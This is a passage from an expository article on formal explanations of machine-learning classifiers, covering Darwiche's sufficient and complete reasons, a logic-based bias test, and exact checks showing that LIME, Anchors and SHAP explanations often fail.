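Bob is a male applicant with good grades who failed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. His admission has two sufficient reasons, "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich hometown". Darwiche and Hirth proved that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason contains a protected feature, though not necessarily the same one, so Bob's admission is biased. He would be rejected if both his gender and his hometown were changed, but not if only one were, so a test that changed one protected feature at a time would miss the bias.

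Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her sufficient reasons are "good grades and passed the exam" and "good grades and rich hometown". The first contains no protected feature, so her admission is unbiased. But the second includes her hometown, which is protected, and this shows that the classifier is biased. A sufficient reason is minimal, so good grades alone can't guarantee admission, and there must be applicants with good grades for whom the hometown makes the difference. For example, Nancy and Heather both have good grades and failed the exam, but only Heather comes from a rich hometown, and only she is admitted.

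An auditor can therefore find bias in a classifier by examining a decision that was fair. But finding no sign of bias in one decision does not show that the classifier is unbiased. If Lisa came from a poorer hometown, the only sufficient reason for the decision would be "good grades and passed the exam", which contains nothing suspicious, although the classifier would be just as biased.

One can check a decision for bias by replacing every unprotected value in its complete reason with "true". The decision is biased if the result can still be false. Lisa's complete reason is "good grades, and either passed the exam or rich hometown", which becomes true whatever her hometown is. Bob's becomes "male or rich hometown", which can be false, so his admission is biased. This method avoids listing all the sufficient reasons, a list that could be extremely long. If the complete reason is stored as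 a circuit, the check takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

Darwiche and Hirth also use complete reasons to precisely define statements of the form "even if … because". For example, Lisa would get in even if she had failed the exam, because she has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. To test such a statement, they change the instance as described and compute the new complete reason. They allow the word "because" only if a single sufficient reason remains.

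The bias test can miss bias if the list of protected features is incomplete. If the college had listed gender but not hometown, Lisa's reasons would not have revealed any bias. The proof also assumes that every combination of feature values is a possible applicant. In a classifier with many related features, the biased decision that it proves must exist might involve a combination that no real person has.

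### Abstraction of the instance

These results bear on Darwiche's thesis that instance abstraction must be the core of any theory of explanation. In its favor, a single formula for each decision yields the sufficient reasons, the necessary reasons and the bias test, and the same operator computes that formula for any classifier that has class formulas. But Ji and Darwiche define general sufficient and necessary reasons directly from the class formula, and only afterwards prove that these reasons can be derived from the general reason. In the tutorial video, Darwiche also covers sufficient reasons before the part called "The complete reasons for decisions: instance abstraction".

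The thesis also leaves open how far the abstraction should go. In his 2020 survey, Darwiche described the complete reason as the most general abstraction of an instance that can trigger the decision. Three years later, the general reason was more abstract still, and in Lara's case it was the class formula itself. An abstraction explains a particular decision only if something limits what it may contain. Darwiche has proposed limiting it either to the instance's own values or to sets that include those values, and he prefers the sets because they give more information. That preference is reasonable, but it does not follow from the idea of abstraction.

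## Guaranteed explanations and approximate ones

Darwiche's explanations are *model-based*, because he computes them from full knowledge of the classifier. The best-known methods are *model-agnostic*, meaning that they only query the classifier and build an explanation from its decisions on some chosen inputs. In his closing remarks, Darwiche writes that such methods "tend to scale better but do not offer hard guarantees", and that one can view their results as approximate explanations.

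The tutorial doesn't measure how good the approximations are. Most of the evidence below comes from Joao Marques-Silva, a computer scientist at the University of Lleida, and his colleagues, who compute exact explanations using a different method from Darwiche's.

### LIME, Anchors and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. LIME first alters the instance in many ways and records the classifier's decision on each altered version. It then fits a simple linear model to those decisions. The user gets a weight for each feature, so Susan's explanation would be three numbers, one for each test. According to *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, by Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, many explainers work in these two stages.

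Anchors, by the same three researchers, returns a rule made of some of the instance's own values, which has the same form as a sufficient reason. An early paper on the method, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), defines a rule's *precision* as the share of instances that get the same decision, among those drawn from a chosen distribution that fit the rule. Anchors looks for a rule that very probably meets a precision threshold, such as 95%, and *MAnchors* (2025) adds that the rule should cover as many instances as possible.

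The Anchors paper also describes an anchor in words, as a rule that fixes the prediction locally so that changes to the other features "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) takes this literally. If the other features don't matter, the rule should pass a logical test of sufficiency, which is stricter than the precision threshold.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also gives each feature a number. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, and treats the features as the players. For any set of features, SHAP uses the model's average output when those features keep the instance's values and the rest vary. A feature's score is the average change in that output when the feature joins the set, over every order in which the features could join. Exact scores usually take too long to compute,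 so the SHAP tool estimates them.

### A pit viper and a toad

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives an example of a misleading rule. A small model sorts animals into seven classes by calculating a score for each class from a single feature and picking the highest. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". (The dataset lists the snake as toothless.) But a toad in the same dataset also fits the rule, and the model classified it as an amphibian.

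The reptile score is 0.0290 for a venomous animal and −0.0445 for any other. The amphibian score is −0.0547 for an animal with a tail and 0.0079 for one without. The toad has neither venom nor a tail, so its amphibian score is higher than its reptile score. The rule from Anchors fails for the toad because it includes neither feature. It does include hair and teeth, which the model does not use.

An exact explanation for the viper is "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail". The model classifies every animal that fits this description as a reptile, whether or not it is venomous.

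### How often the rules fail

Ignatiev and colleagues ran the same check on five datasets about income, loans, credit and reoffending. They trained boosted trees, which add up the scores of many decision trees, and collected a LIME and an Anchors explanation for every distinct instance. LIME requires the number of features to return as an input, so they set this to the length of an exact explanation. A solver then searched for any possible instance that matched the explanation but got a different decision.

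| Dataset | Features | LIME: not sufficient | Anchors: not sufficient | Average length, Anchors | Average length, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 12 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending | 9 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism | 15 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas | 11 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german | 21 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchors did well on the lending data, where one or two features usually determine the decision. On the German credit data, exact explanations need nine features on average, but Anchors typically returned about two.

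A rule fails this test if it has even one counterexample, however rare. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (also 2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured how far the rules were from being sufficient. They trained binarized neural networks on three of the datasets and took 300 Anchors rules for each. They then used a program called an approximate model counter to estimate what share of all the instances fitting each rule got the same decision.

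Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99. The counted precision differed from this by an average of 0.13 on the lending dataset, 0.25 on recidivism and 0.34 on adult. A typical rule for the adult data therefore held for about two-thirds of the instances that matched it. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only instances that shared at least half of the remaining features with the original instance, the differences fell to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

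The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors. The first count gave equal weight to every combination of feature values, including combinations that no applicant would have, while Anchors estimates precision on inputs drawn from its own distribution. Some of the gap may come from that difference rather than from bad estimates. But the gaps that remained near the original instance are large for rules with a claimed precision of 99%.

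### Testing SHAP

SHAP doesn't return a rule, so nobody can check its scores for sufficiency directly. Instead, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, ask whether a feature that appears in no sufficient reason gets a score of zero, and whether every other feature gets a different score. One of their examples is a model with two features and a numerical output:

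| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The instance to explain is the last row. Its first feature alone guarantees the output of 1, and the second feature is irrelevant. The SHAP scores are computed from four average outputs: 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only the first fixed, 1.25 with only the second fixed, and 1 with both fixed. The first feature adds 0.25 when fixed first and subtracts 0.25 when fixed second, so its score, the average of the two, is 0. The second feature adds 0.5 when fixed first and nothing when fixed second, so its score is 0.25. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) reports the same pair of scores.

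A defender of SHAP could answer that the scores correctly measure what they are meant to measure, since learning the second feature does raise the average output if one doesn't yet know the first. The example also depends on outputs that make the first feature's two effects cancel exactly. But anyone who takes a score of zero to mean that a feature didn't matter will be wrong here. Létoffé and colleagues also describe models with smoothly varying outputs in which the same problem occurs.

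Their remedy, a tool called nuSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the average output with 1 if the set of features is sufficient for the decision and 0 if not. In the example, the first feature then scores 1 and the second scores 0.

They compared the two tools' rankings on 11 datasets, using 50 instances from each tabular dataset and 20 images of handwritten digits. The overlap measure runs from 0 to 1 and covers only the top five features, with most of the weight on the first three. When they ranked features by signed SHAP scores, the average overlap was 0.84 for the iris flowers and 0.70 for a six-feature logic function, but only 0.37 for the adult dataset, 0.05 for an insurance dataset with 85 features and 0.00 for the digits. Létoffé and colleagues see "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is fair for most of the larger datasets but too strong for the two with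 the highest overlap.

In *The Explanation Game*, the first report of this experiment, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) admit that exact checks of sufficiency are unlikely to scale to large models. The nuSHAP tool therefore checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, the same ones SHAP used. A sample of 784-pixel images leaves almost every combination of pixels untested, so the zero overlap on the digits is poor evidence about which ranking is closer to the truth. An efficient exact version is also unlikely. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so any score that always respects relevance is hard to compute too.

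### Marques-Silva's verdict and his solvers

Marques-Silva is much harsher on the model-agnostic methods than Darwiche is. The abstract for his June 10 talk in Montreal, in UQAM's *Applications of SAT Solvers in Rigorous Explainable AI* (2026), calls the use of non-symbolic methods for explanation "unworthy of trust". In the abstract of another talk, *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026), he writes that many of these methods can produce wrong results. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant published conclusions that rely on SHAP.

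In the tests, 97% of the Anchors rules for lending were both sufficient and minimal, so not every approximate explanation is bad. But almost all of the rules for german credit failed, and a user can't tell from a rule alone which group it resembles. This is a good reason to want an exact check for high-stakes decisions, even if one accepts Darwiche's milder description.

Darwiche gets his guarantees by compiling the classifier once and then answering many questions from the result. Marques-Silva instead translates the classifier into logical constraints. Each time he wants an explanation, he calls a solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy all the constraints.

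For example, the model of animals classifies a bear as a mammal. The algorithm starts with all of the bear's feature values and tries to drop them one at a time. It drops "no feathers", and the solver searches for an animal that shares the bear's other values but is classified differently. There is none, so that value stays out. When the algorithm tries to drop "gives milk" as well, the solver finds a counterexample, a feathered animal without milk that the model would classify as a bird, so "gives milk" has to stay. The algorithm can drop everything else, so "gives milk" is a sufficient reason by itself. The algorithm runs the solver at most once per feature.

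Ignatiev and colleagues expect solving on demand to scale better, while compilation makes it possible to analyze explanations in aggregate. Solving is still NP-hard in general, but Marques-Silva argues in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) that people make too much of this. The simplex algorithm for linear programming also takes exponential time in the worst case, but rarely does in practice.

For some classifiers, neither a solver nor compilation is necessary. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues found a fast way to compute sufficient reasons for naive Bayes classifiers, the type that Darwiche's group had first compiled. Darwiche cites the result in the tutorial. Compiling such a classifier to get one explanation would waste effort, but compilation is worthwhile for explaining thousands of decisions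 or measuring robustness over every possible instance.

### The models people use

A more basic problem is that exact methods can't handle many of the models people most want to explain. A user of a large neural network can run LIME or SHAP on it today, and without them may have no explanation at all. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, acknowledge that exact explanation has succeeded only on relatively small neural networks.

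One response is to use only models that exact methods can handle, such as boosted trees and random forests, which are widely used. For a loan or a medical decision, one might reasonably prefer a model whose decisions can be explained with certainty. Choosing such a model doesn't help someone who has to explain a large network already in use.

Another response is to require logical sufficiency only over a sample of inputs, as nuSHAP does. The check is then fast for any classifier, but an explanation may fail outside the sample. For example, suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when its two features differ, and the sample contains only the instances (0, 0) and (0, 1). "The second feature is 0" looks sufficient for a "no", although the unseen instance (1, 0) gets a "yes". Amgoud and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can always return an explanation, keep it minimal and avoid contradictions,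 where one instance fits the explanations for two different decisions.

### Reasons too long to read

Guaranteed explanations can also be hard to understand. The ionosphere forest had hundreds of sufficient reasons per decision, and in the German credit data even a single reason could be long. A loan officer may well learn more from an explanation with two conditions that is usually right than from one with nine conditions that is always right.

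Looking for the shortest sufficient reason helps a little. On the german data, it cut the average length from 9.0 features to 6.3, but replacing a faulty Anchors rule then took 63 seconds on average instead of 8. A more promising compromise would be to keep the short rule and measure its precision with the logic-based counting method of Narodytska and colleagues. The user would then see two conditions and a reliable estimate of how often the rule is correct. This requires a logical encoding of the model, so it doesn't help with the largest networks either.

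### Impossible instances

An exact guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including some that can't occur, and this can make an explanation longer than it needs to be. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) illustrates the problem with two features, gender and pregnancy. If a classifier gives a "yes" to anyone who is a woman or pregnant, the only sufficient reason for a man's "no" is "male and not pregnant", because a pregnant man would get a "yes". With a constraint that rules out pregnant men, "male" is enough.

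Checking only the possible instances solves that problem, but a sufficient reason can then include a feature the classifier never uses. Suppose a classifier gives a "yes" to anyone who isn't pregnant and never uses gender. If the check leaves out pregnant men because they are impossible, "male" becomes a sufficient reason for a man's "yes", just as "not pregnant" is. In Darwiche and Hirth's bias test, a protected feature in any sufficient reason proves that the classifier is biased, so an auditor who excluded pregnant men would wrongly conclude that this classifier uses gender.

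Cooper and Amgoud solve this by comparing how many instances each reason covers. "Not pregnant" covers every man and also some women, so they keep it and discard "male", which covers only the men. The same rule can also shorten the list of reasons. In another of their examples, the decision depends on one feature, which is 1 exactly when at least about half of the others are 1. With 21 features, checking only the possible instances gives 184,757 minimal reasons for one decision, and comparing coverage leaves just one. However, even a single explanation becomes much harder to compute. Cooper and Amgoud also propose a version based on samples, which needs less computation but can again produce explanations that contradict one another.

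### Whether explanations help people

An explanation can be logically correct and still not help anyone make a better decision. In a footnote to the tutorial, Darwiche cites a large literature in philosophy and social science on how people explain things, including Tim Miller's 2019 survey, and notes that its definitions of contrastive explanation are not always compatible. A necessary reason has a precise meaning in logic, but it may not be what a person wants when they ask why.

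Studies with people raise doubts about Shapley-based explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examines 3,735 interactions between people and AI systems that used them. Standard numerical measures of explanation quality poorly predicted how clear people found the explanations, and explanations could make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the European Union's data protection law, one participant thought SHAP explanations made the model understandable, while two others called them possibly misleading. Some found the plots confusing, and one preferred written text.

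Sufficient reasons are at least easy to put into words. But both studies tested Shapley-based explanations, so they don't show whether people would do better with guaranteed ones. A guarantee might even worsen overconfidence. It covers only the classifier's behavior, but a doctor who hears that an explanation is certain may become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.
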